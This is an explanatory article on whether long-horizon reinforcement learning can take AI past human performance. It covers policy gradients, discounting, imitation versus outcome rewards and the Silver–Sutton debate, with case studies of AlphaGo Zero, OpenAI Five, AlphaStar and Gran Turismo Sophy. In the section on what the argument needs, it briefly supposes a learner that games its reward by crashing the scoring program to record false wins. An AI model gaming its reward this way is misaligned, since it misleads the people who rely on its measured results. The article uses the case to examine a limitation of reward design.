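# Long-horizon reinforcement learning as a route past human performance: the case for and against

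## What long-horizon reinforcement learning is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, and a training program adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In supervised learning, a system instead learns to reproduce the correct answers supplied with its training examples. Reinforcement learning became widely known through game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at Go in 2016. AI developers now also apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A task is "long-horizon" if the system takes many actions before it receives a score, as in playing a full game, repairing software or, at the far end, completing a project that would take a person weeks.

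The score doesn't have to depend on how closely the AI copies people or on which answers they prefer, so some researchers expect reinforcement learning to take AI beyond what humans can demonstrate or judge. Others expect that as tasks get longer, the method will have too few successes to learn from or will cost too much.

### An agent that repairs software

The definitions here follow the set-up in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues, 2025), which describes training a language model to fix bugs in software projects. The model gets a user's written report of a bug and a copy of the project inside a sealed-off computer environment, where it can search and read files, replace lines and run code. The attempt ends when the model issues a submit command. A program scores the attempt only after that, by running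 the project's tests on the model's copy.

Each command the model writes is an *action*, $a_t$. The environment returns an *observation*, $o_t$, which is the command's output or an error message. The model has no access to the complete state of the machine, so it chooses each action based on the history of the attempt so far, $h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t)$, where $o_0$ is the bug report. The *policy*, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, gives the probability of each possible next action after that history. Here the policy is the language model itself, and $\theta$ stands for its 72 billion adjustable parameters. Because the policy is probabilistic, the same model can try to fix the same bug ten times in ten different ways, and training relies on that variety.

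An *episode* is one complete attempt, from the bug report to the final score. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introductory text, lists "trajectory" and "rollout" as synonyms. A *reward*, $r_t$, is the number that follows an action, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards over the episode. For the repair agent, every reward is zero until the end, when it is 1 if the final patch passes the tests and 0 if it does not, so the return equals the final reward. In practice, Golubev and colleagues also penalized attempts that ran past a set number of steps. The aim of training is to find parameters $\theta$ that maximize the expected return.

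### Demonstrations, rankings and outcomes

A developer who wants a better repair agent can draw on three sources of training signal.

| Signal | What people supply | What training does with it | For the repair agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Records of the task, done well | Makes the recorded actions more probable | A programmer's own sequence of commands and edits |
| Preference rankings | Judgements of which output is better | Fits a reward model to the judgements, then trains the policy to score well on it | An engineer's choice between two patches |
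| Outcome rewards | A task and a way to check the result | Makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more probable | The test suite's verdict on the final patch |

Demonstrations carry the most information per example, because every recorded action is a training target, but a person or another model must first be able to do the task. Several of the repair agents that Golubev and colleagues compared with their own learned from the records of a stronger model. Rankings are easier for people to provide, because they only have to recognise the better patch. People can't judge millions of attempts, however, so developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict people's choices, and then train the policy to score well on those predictions. According to Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, this was the first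 form of reinforcement learning applied to language models.

With outcome rewards, the skilled performer and the judge are both replaced by a *verifier*, which is a program, a proof checker or another model that decides whether the result is correct. Chen and colleagues used this method to train a 32-billion-parameter model in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated consumer apps such as email, payments and music. They trained it on 24 scenarios, and the reward was the fraction of automatic checks passed. The model did better than a version trained on the benchmark's own solution code, and it beat an agent built on OpenAI's much larger o1 model by 9 percentage points. This is only one benchmark, and it already had exact checks. People still have to pick the tasks and write the tests, and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, calls such training environments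 "human furnished playgrounds".

### The policy-gradient update

How does a verdict of 0 or 1 change 72 billion parameters? Training a neural network means moving its parameters along a slope, and a test suite has no slope. The probability that the policy gives to each episode does have one. Write $P_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of episode $\tau$ under the current parameters and $R(\tau)$ for its return. The expected return is then

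$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

To find the direction in which $J$ rises fastest, take the gradient and apply the identity $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

This is an average over episodes that the policy itself produces, so a developer can estimate it by running the policy. The probability of an episode is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each response. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and taking the gradient removes the environment's terms because they do not depend on $\theta$, which leaves only $\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$. The developer therefore has to be able to run the software, but can do without a theory of how it behaves.

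One refinement turns this into the form that people actually use. Sample $K$ attempts at the same bug, with returns $R_1, \dots, R_K$ and average $\bar R$, and weight each attempt by its distance from the average:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(R_k - \bar R\big)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big(a_t^{(k)} \mid h_t^{(k)}\big).$$

In words: raise the probability of every action in the attempts that scored above average, and lower it in the attempts that scored below. The difference $R_k - \bar R$ is the attempt's *advantage*. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the same introduction, has the proof that subtracting a fixed baseline leaves the expected gradient alone. Probabilities always sum to one, so what a change in $\theta$ adds to some episodes it takes from others, and a constant multiplied by that balance averages out at zero. What the baseline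 buys is a less noisy estimate. (An average that includes the attempt's own score shrinks the estimate slightly; Chen and colleagues correct for this with a factor of $K/(K-1)$, which only changes the size of the step.)

Golubev and colleagues sampled ten attempts per bug in the first stage of their training. If three of the ten pass, the average reward is 0.3, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.7 and each failing one −0.3. They then divided each advantage by the group's standard deviation, about 0.46 here, which gives 1.5 and −0.65. Chen and colleagues got better results without that division, so it is an engineering choice rather than a requirement. If all ten attempts pass, or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that bug in that round.

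The same number multiplies every token of the attempt. If an agent runs fifteen useless searches and then finds the fix, the searches are reinforced along with the fix, and this noise grows with the length of the episode. A *value function*, a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given point in an episode, provides a baseline that can change from step to step. Many systems also limit how far a single update can move the policy, because the estimated update is only valid near the policy that produced the data. The best-known method that does this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

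### How long is long

The *training horizon* is the distance between a decision and the reward used to evaluate it. In a repair, this distance shrinks from the whole episode for the first command to almost nothing for the last. It can be measured in steps, tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) or clock time, and the choice of unit changes which tasks look long.

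How long a task is depends on the unit used to measure it. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) caps each repair attempt at 100 turns, with roughly one command per turn, and at 131,072 tokens. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the program picks an action every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 times per game. That is about 200 times the number of commands in the longest repair. But Chen and colleagues treat each token the model writes as an action, and on that count the repair can easily be longer than the game, even though some of its 131,072 tokens are output from the environment. Clock time is a third measure. Berner and colleagues ran their games at about half speed, because that let them run more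 than twice as many in parallel, and a single episode could take up to two hours.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) distinguishes a task's horizon, which is the number of decisions it requires, from a model's context, which is the number of tokens it can take in at once. A model with a short context can work through a long task if software summarises the earlier steps.

Many systems do not give distant rewards their full weight. They multiply a reward that lies $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1:

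$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

In a task that never ends, a $\gamma$ below 1 keeps this sum finite if the rewards are bounded. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats discounting as an assumption that the interaction has a probability of $1-\gamma$ of ending at each step. It would then last $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average. The weights $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \cdots$ also add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Researchers call this number the *effective horizon* and use it as a rule of thumb for how far ahead the training signal reaches.

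*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of $\gamma = 0.99$, for which the effective horizon is $1/0.01 = 100$ steps. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight, and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 0.004%, which is negligible for most purposes. With $\gamma = 0.9997$, the effective horizon is $1/0.0003$, or about 3,333 steps, and a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 74% of its weight. At Dota 2's pace, the effective horizon is 13 seconds with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 7.4 minutes with $\gamma = 0.9997$.

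OpenAI raised $\gamma$ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during one training run for OpenAI Five, and described the second value as a half-life of five minutes. This is consistent with the effective horizon of 7.4 minutes, since a reward's weight falls to 50% at the half-life and to 37% at the effective horizon. Berner and colleagues later took an already skilled agent and continued its training at several horizons. Agents trained at longer horizons won more games, up to the longest horizon tested (between 6 and 12 minutes), but the gains diminished. At $\gamma = 0.9997$, a victory 20,000 steps away still counts for only 0.25% of its full value at the opening move. Smaller rewards along the way, for things such as gathering resources, partly made up for this.

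Golubev and colleagues' repair agent does not discount rewards. Its return is a plain sum ($\gamma = 1$), so the training horizon of its first command is the entire attempt. The undiscounted sum is valid because every episode has to end. When a language-model system does discount, its horizon depends on the unit. A $\gamma$ of 0.99 spans a whole repair if applied per command, but only a short paragraph if applied per token.

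These lengths all differ from the "time horizon" often cited in discussions of AI progress, which comes from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. It measures ability, whereas the training horizon describes how developers set up the training. The two can differ greatly. A repair that would take an engineer four hours might take a model sixty commands and twenty minutes of computing. A model might also manage tasks much longer than any episode it trained on, if what it learned on the short ones carries over.

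### Prediction first, reinforcement after

Before developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model, they train it to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it written by people. The resulting *base model* is already a policy, since it gives a probability to every possible next token (Patel even calls this imitation a form of reinforcement learning with episodes one token long). Demonstrations then teach the model to follow instructions, preference rankings adjust the manner and quality of its answers, and outcome rewards train it on mathematics, code and the use of tools. Golubev and colleagues started near the end of that sequence, with a model that followed instructions but solved only 11% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, often because it formatted its commands badly. They had it attempt each training bug ten times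 and trained it to copy the 6,548 attempts that passed, which raised its score to 20%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 39%. In October 2026 Liu and colleagues reported a rise from 47% to 62% for a model with only about 4 billion parameters. The absolute scores should be read with some caution, because Chen, Wang and Qu point out that a good share of reported solutions on benchmarks of this family reflect weak tests or leaked training data. In both projects, though, reinforcement learning started from a policy that could already fix some of the bugs.

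The disputed claim is that language models will outperform the best human practitioners at real work if developers train them by reinforcement learning on outcome rewards and lengthen the episodes until each one covers a whole piece of that work. According to the claim, this training won't require those practitioners to demonstrate the work or rank attempts at it.

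## Why reward could take a learner past its teachers

The argument that reward could take a learner past its teachers has three premises. A model that imitates its demonstrators perfectly scores the same as they do. A model trained on rankings improves only as far as the judge can tell better from worse. An outcome reward needs only a result that someone can check, and checking a result is often much easier than producing it. If all three premises hold, outcome rewards, unlike demonstrations and rankings, can teach a model things that no person could have shown it or picked out for it.

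### A game with two moves

Suppose a game comes down to one choice. Move A wins 50% of the time and move B wins 80%, but nobody knows these win rates. Expert players choose A in 70% of their games and B in 30%.

A perfect imitator copies those frequencies, so it wins at the same rate as the experts, $0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.59$. More recordings of expert games would only make the copy more exact.

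If a judge ranks the moves and shares the majority's mistaken view that A is better, the reward model learns to score A higher. Training then pushes the policy towards A until it plays nothing else, and it wins 50% of its games, which is fewer than the experts win.

With an outcome reward, the policy can start as the imitator and score 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Its average score is 0.59. Move A's average advantage is $0.50 - 0.59 = -0.09$ and move B's is $0.80 - 0.59 = +0.21$, so the update makes B more probable. The average rises as B becomes more common, but it stays between 0.50 and 0.80, so updates keep favoring B until the policy plays it every time and wins 80%.

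Single games can mislead the learner. If it tries each move once, there is a 10% chance that A wins and B loses ($0.5 \times 0.2$), and then the update favors A, the worse move. There is a 40% chance that B wins and A loses ($0.8 \times 0.5$), and then the update favors B. In the remaining half, the two results match and nothing changes. Over many games the updates favor B on balance, even though nobody involved knew which move was better.

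### Imitators that beat every teacher

The premise about imitation is true of exact imitators, but people seldom use a model as an exact imitator. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied when a model can earn more reward than the best of the $k$ experts whose behaviour it learned from. They first proved that an exact imitator never can. Its probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities, and expected reward is linear in those probabilities, so

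$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

An average can't exceed its largest member. (The proof assumes that all the experts face the same situations and contribute equally to the data.)

Lowering a model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how it picks among its options, can let it outperform the experts it imitates. At temperature 1, the model picks each option with the probability it learned. As the temperature approaches zero, it picks the most probable option every time, which amounts to a vote among the experts in which the most common choice wins. Suppose the experts find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise split evenly among six bad moves, at 10% each. An exact imitator would play the best move 40% of the time, while a model that always picks the most common move would play it every time.

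Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They took about a billion games from the website Lichess and trained separate models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. The models were given only the text of the moves and the results, without a board or the rules. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, where the low temperature stopped the model from blundering.

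However, the model capped at 1500 did not get better than its teachers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player plays like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. They found less variety in the stronger players' moves, which is consistent with this explanation. They also stress that they have shown only that a model can remove errors, not that it can discover solutions a human expert could not devise.

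In the two-move game, the vote picks A and wins 50% of the time, which is worse than exact imitation. Most of the experts wrongly prefer A, and a vote makes shared errors worse.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, measured how far these effects go. The researchers simulated experts who each held some true and some false beliefs about a fictional world, and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the text these experts produced. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, and whose errors were independent, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Real people often share misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out, and then a vote doesn't help. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know. Lawyers write more about law than other people, so the most probable answer to a legal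 question may be a lawyer's answer even if most people are wrong about it.

They also describe a third route, which is to combine facts. If one expert knows which company a woman works for and another knows which city the company is in, a model that has learned both facts may be able to name the city she works in, though neither expert could. This goes further than averaging out mistakes, and it may well matter a great deal in science, where useful facts are often scattered across fields. The facts still have to be in the data, so the premise holds in a weaker form. Imitation can take a model past any one of its teachers, but their combined knowledge limits how far it can go.

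### Judges and checkers

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) is by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that when people score an agent's actions without seeing the consequences, its performance usually has "an impenetrable ceiling", because the agent can't discover strategies that the raters undervalue.

That ceiling can be well above the demonstrators' level. A judge who sees that B is the better move would take the learner to an 80% win rate, compared with the experts' 59%, even if the judge couldn't play. Even an unreliable judge would do. If the judge prefers B in 55 comparisons out of 100, the reward model will score B slightly higher, and a policy that fully maximises that score will play B every time. But rankings can't overcome a consistent bias towards A because, as with imitation, training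 can average out scattered errors but not shared ones.

Silver and Sutton's remedy is the *grounded reward*, a signal that comes from the consequences of an action. People can still supply it. Someone who eats a cake and reports how it tasted gives a grounded reward, while an expert who only reads the recipe and rates it is prejudging it.

The premise about checking is easiest to see in mathematics. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm a proof of a theorem. Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a system that writes proofs in a formal language. It started from around a hundred thousand proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more using the checker. AlphaProof became the first program to reach medal standard at the International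 Mathematical Olympiad.

Outside mathematics, games and code, the premise is much weaker. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent working on global warming could be rewarded based on carbon dioxide measurements. But a plan to cut emissions might take a week to write and decades to check, and even then its effect would be hard to separate from everything else that happened in the meantime.

They also want users to be able to steer the agent, and they sketch a neural network that would choose and combine signals to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fit, these might be heart rate, sleep and step count. The network would adjust the mix according to how satisfied the user is. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, an undated post on a personal blog, objects that this leaves out the difficult part, which is deciding which observations should become rewards and which should take priority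 when two conflict. This seems right. Someone who gets up at five to run will take more steps and sleep less, and the sketch contains no rule for weighing one against the other except the user's satisfaction, which is again a human judgement, though at least one made after the consequences.

The essay's other argument is that human data is running out. Silver and Sutton write that the knowledge to be gained from it is close to a limit in mathematics, coding and science, and that progress from supervised learning alone is "demonstrably slowing", but they give no measurements of either. Their stronger point is that new theorems and technologies aren't in the existing data, though some new results may follow from combining things people have already written down.

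### Is reward enough?

Four years earlier, Silver and Sutton had co-written *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposed more broadly that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. One of its examples is an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To do this well in the natural world, the agent would need to recognise pebbles, understand tides, use vehicles and perhaps persuade people to help. Silver and colleagues conjecture that a powerful enough learner in a rich enough environment would acquire these abilities from the one reward.

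"Reward is enough" also argues that learning from a fixed set of recordings would be too limited. Even a large collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that acts for itself can try things that aren't in the recordings and see whether they work.

One complaint, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), is that the hypothesis is too vague to mean much and rests on repeated assertion. This is partly fair, because if an agent fails to develop some ability, a defender can always reply that the agent was not powerful enough or its environment not rich enough. Silver and colleagues also offer no guarantee about how much experience the learning would take, which is the main question for anyone who has to pay for it.

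Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to using a single number as the reward. Most real tasks have several aims, and the usual way to combine them is a weighted sum, which rules out some compromises. A delivery robot might have three possible policies, where one scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and a third scores 4 for each. If the weights add up to 1, one of the extreme policies always gets a weighted sum of at least 5, while the balanced policy gets 4. The balanced policy is therefore never selected, though it is probably the one people want.

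A designer could avoid this problem by rewarding the lower of the two scores. But Vamplew and colleagues add that an agent given only one combined number has no basis for adapting when its user's priorities change, whereas one that tracks speed and safety separately can adapt almost at once. They also think maximising a single number makes unsafe behaviour more likely.

Neither objection weakens the narrower argument about outcome rewards much. A model can become better than any programmer at fixing bugs without its reward producing every kind of intelligence, and a test suite's pass or fail works reasonably well as a single-number reward. The objection about conflicting aims becomes more serious as the work gets broader, because a months-long project has many aims and test results measure few of them.

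### Is human data a dead end or a useful start?

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, Patel and Sutton disagreed about whether a model needs teachers at all if outcome rewards can take it past them. Patel suggested that it does, because imitation gives a language model reasonable ways to approach a problem, so that it gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can then build on those. Sutton argued that language models learn what a person did in a given situation, and that nothing in that training defines a right action. In his view, a language model can't serve as prior knowledge, because without a goal there is no truth for that knowledge to be about.

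Patel's counterexample was mathematics, where language models trained with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to computation, whereas an agent has to learn about the physical world by acting in it and seeing what happens. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), he had argued that methods that rely on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that scale with computing power. He told Patel that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and switch later, but that in practice this "has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that they get locked into their initial approach.

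Patel points out in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* that AlphaGo was superhuman even though it learned from human games before it trained on its own. AlphaZero, a later program that used no human games, was stronger. Patel compares human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but which civilisation needed to get from water wheels to solar panels.

Patel has the stronger argument on whether human data can be a useful start. Sutton accepts that people can supply prior knowledge once there is a reward to check it against, and a verifier provides such a reward. In the two-move game, the experts' habits are a bad guide to which move is better, but they are still useful because the experts sometimes play B. Starting from nothing is unusually easy in board games, because when two beginners play each other, one usually wins. But a policy that types random characters will almost never repair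 a program, whereas Golubev and colleagues' agent could already fix some bugs before they trained it.

Sutton's case is stronger on learning after deployment. A deployed language model generally doesn't update its parameters as it works, so it can't learn the particulars of a job the way a new employee does. Patel concedes this gap and expects successors to today's language models to look more like what Sutton has in mind.

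### What the argument needs

The two-move game is easy in ways that real work is not. The argument carries over to long tasks only if four conditions hold.

1. The learner has to reach some successes. The experts played B in 30% of their games, so the policy soon tried it. If a task needs ten correct choices in a row and the policy makes each one correctly 30% of the time, it will succeed about once in 170,000 attempts, and until then it learns nothing.

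2. Credit has to go to the right actions. In a game with one move, the result can only reflect that move, but in a long episode the useless actions share the credit. When Patel asked about a start-up that pays off after ten years, Sutton's answer was a value function: a good step raises the estimate, and that rise rewards the step immediately. This works only if the estimates are good. Silver and colleagues wrote in 2021 that learning from long streams of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback.

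3. Episodes have to be affordable. It takes about 18 tries of each move to tell B from A with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors). If a game lasts a minute, that is a little over half an hour of play. If each try is a month-long project, it is three years of work, unless the projects can run in parallel.

4. The reward has to measure what people want. Suppose there is a third move, C, which always loses but crashes the scoring program in a way that makes it record a win. Training on the recorded outcome will settle on C, with a recorded win rate of 100% and a real one of zero. A judge who watched the games would have rejected C straight away.

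## Games: search and self-play

Games come closer than almost any other task to meeting these four conditions, and they have produced the clearest cases of programs that outplay the best people. The most carefully controlled comparison is in Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that built AlphaGo, trained the same neural network once on human games and once on games the program played against itself.

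### How AlphaGo Zero trains itself

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, was first trained on human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Nature*, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero's training as a cycle in which a network proposes moves, a search improves on them, and the improved moves become the network's next training targets.

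The network takes in the current board and the seven positions before it. It outputs a probability $P$ for each possible move and a value $v$ between −1 and +1, which estimates who will win. Training starts from random parameters, so at first both outputs are meaningless.

Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using a method called *Monte Carlo tree search*. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move $a$ with the highest

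$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+N(a)}.$$

Here $N(a)$ is the number of earlier simulations that tried move $a$, $N_{\text{total}}$ is the sum of those counts over all available moves, $Q(a)$ is the average value of the positions the move led to, and $c$ is a constant that controls how much the search explores. The search therefore starts with the moves the network favours and shifts towards those with higher average values. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates its value, and the program averages that estimate into $Q$ for every move that led there. After the last simulation, the program chooses its move based on how often the simulations tried each one.

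The two-move game from the previous section shows why this helps. Suppose the network imitates the experts, giving A a probability of 70% and B 30%, but its value estimates for later positions are accurate. Then $Q$ is 0 for A, which wins half its games, and 0.6 for B, which wins 80%. If $c$ is 1 and the first ten simulations tried A seven times and B three times, the formula gives about 0.28 for A and 0.84 for B, so the next simulation tries B. After 1,600 simulations, B has received about 97% of them.

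When a game is over, the program stores each position with the proportions $\pi$ that the search recommended and the result $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\log P(a),$$

plus a small penalty on large parameters. The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result, and the second pulls the network's proposals towards the search's recommendations. In the example, the network would learn to propose B about 97% of the time, and the next search would start from there.

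The example assumed accurate value estimates, which a random network does not have. The network learns them gradually from the results of its own games, and the search can then use them to find better moves.

AlphaGo Zero has a separate policy target for each position, so training can reinforce a good move even in a lost game. The policy-gradient update for the repair agent instead weights every action in an attempt by the same number. In AlphaGo Zero, all positions in a game share the final result, but it trains only the value estimate. To compute the policy targets, the program must be able to try out moves and take them back, which it can do because it has the exact rules of Go.

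Silver and colleagues added two safeguards. During training, they added random noise to the network's proposals so that every legal move had some chance of being tried. They also required each new version of the network to win more than 55% of 400 games against the current best version before it could generate training games.

### Self-play against human games

The first training run took about three days and 4.9 million games. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design to predict moves in amateur games from KGS, an online Go server, and then compared the two approaches on professional games.

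| | Trained on human games | Self-play, 3 days | Self-play, 40 days (larger network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional's move predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner (lower is better) | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves and was the stronger player early on, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train. The self-play network also had lower measured error in predicting which professional would win, though the manuscript's text has this reversed. Part of this gap in predicting winners may arise because the human-trained network's training gave very little weight to that task.

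AlphaGo Zero's moves also suggest that self-play went beyond copying. During training, it found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favoured previously unknown variations. It also learned in an unusual order. Human beginners learn early about "ladders", capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

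After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero used four of Google's specialised AI chips in the match, while the earlier version used 48.

The human-trained network only imitated human play, so these results don't confirm Sutton's suspicion that human data does harm. AlphaGo Master is a closer test. It used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, and it beat top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11. However, Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board, so the result can't be attributed to the human games alone. The experiments do show that a program can learn to play Go at this level without human games.

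Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength also comes from searching during play. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, the 40-day version was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Even without search, the trained network was a strong player, rated only slightly below the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015.

DeepMind built less human knowledge into its later programs. It gave AlphaGo Zero the rules, a network shaped to fit the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value. AlphaZero did not use this symmetry, and DeepMind used one design for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning in games, AlphaZero was still slightly stronger than AlphaGo Zero at Go. It also beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, while examining far fewer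 positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) gives 80,000 per second for AlphaZero and 70 million for Stockfish. MuZero searched using learned predictions of the consequences of moves instead of the rules, though it still needed the real game for practice.

### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

In Go, both players can see the whole board, and a game lasts about 150 moves. In Dota 2, each team sees only the area near its own units, and a game takes about 20,000 steps. OpenAI Five had between 8,000 and 80,000 possible actions at a typical step, so looking just two steps ahead would mean considering at least 64 million sequences. OpenAI trained the policy with PPO on games of self-play, 80% of them against the latest version and 20% against older ones, and did not use tree search.

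Berner and colleagues raised the effective horizon from one minute to 14 during the project, but they relied heavily on intermediate rewards. A win was worth 5 points to each member of the team. Destroying an enemy barracks had a base value of 6, but every reward except the win shrank as the game went on. The agents also earned points for gold, experience and health.

OpenAI also tried rewarding only the win in a smaller experiment. The agent learned far more slowly but still came to beat a hand-written program consistently. This suggests the extra rewards mainly sped up learning, although nobody has shown that rewarding only the win would be enough to reach championship level.

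In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. That total includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, which OpenAI counted as wins. Without them, the win rate is 99.0%.

The training took ten months and 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, or about $6.7 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. The computing figure covers only the updates to the network, which accounted for roughly 30% of the cost. Running the games and choosing the actions made up most of the rest. OpenAI later trained a new agent from scratch with the finished setup. This training took two months and 150 petaflop/s-days, and the new agent won more than 98% of its games against the version that had beaten the champions.

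The matches were restricted to 17 of the game's 117 playable characters and excluded a few items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules, rather than the policy, determined which items to buy and which abilities to improve. But OpenAI used almost no human game data. The only exception was during training, when the program randomly varied the items that characters bought, based on what people usually buy.

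AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, relied much more on human data. DeepMind (2019) first trained agents to imitate human games, then had them play in a *league*, where some agents trained specifically to beat certain others. Human replays continued to guide training after the imitation stage. Berner and colleagues note that AlphaStar conditioned its decisions about what to build, and in what order, on statistics from human games.

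AlphaStar's result is also weaker evidence for surpassing the best humans than the results in Go or Dota 2. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that it reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races and ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players. That leaves about one ranked player in 500 at or above its level.

### Racing against people

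Gran Turismo Sophy, built by Sony AI, raced in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation driving game. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports that it learned to get around a track within a few hours. A day or two later it was faster than 95% of the human players in the paper's data. Over at least nine more days of training, it drove more than 45,000 hours and cut its lap time by tenths of a second.

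In July 2021, Sophy beat three of the world's top drivers in individual time trials. Four Sophy cars then raced against a team of four leading human drivers and lost, 86–70. Sony's researchers changed the training, the rewards and the mix of opponents, and enlarged the network. Sophy won the October rematch 104–52. So although Sophy was already faster than any human driver, its designers had to improve it further before it could win a team race.

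Part of the difficulty was the reward. When the agent earned points only for progress around the track, it learned to follow a fast opponent rather than risk a collision by overtaking, so the researchers added a reward for passing. Sportsmanship was harder to specify because human judges decide which driver caused a collision, and their decisions depend on context. When the researchers tried to write rules for assigning blame, the agent drove too aggressively, so they eventually penalised it for every collision, whoever was at fault.

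Self-play alone was also not enough. A human may brake slightly earlier for a corner than Sophy would, and an agent that had raced only against copies of itself would run into the back of the human's car. Wurman and colleagues therefore trained it against a mixture of opponents, including older agents and the game's slower built-in drivers. A retired competitive player also picked out important racing situations that rarely came up, and the researchers had the agent practise them.

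### Why games suit reinforcement learning

The method works unusually well in all of these games because the rules define the result, a simulator reproduces the task, and the opponents can improve along with the learner.

Games have a clear result, so nobody has to judge how good the play was. But only the Go, chess and shogi programs learned from the result alone. People designed detailed rewards for Dota 2 and Gran Turismo, and in Dota 2 this included deciding how much a barracks was worth.

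Because the game is a computer program, the simulator is exact, and developers can usually run many copies at once. Gran Turismo is a partial exception because it runs only in real time, so Sony used 10 to 20 PlayStations with up to 20 cars on each. Ten consoles with 20 cars each can accumulate 45,000 hours of driving in a little over nine days.

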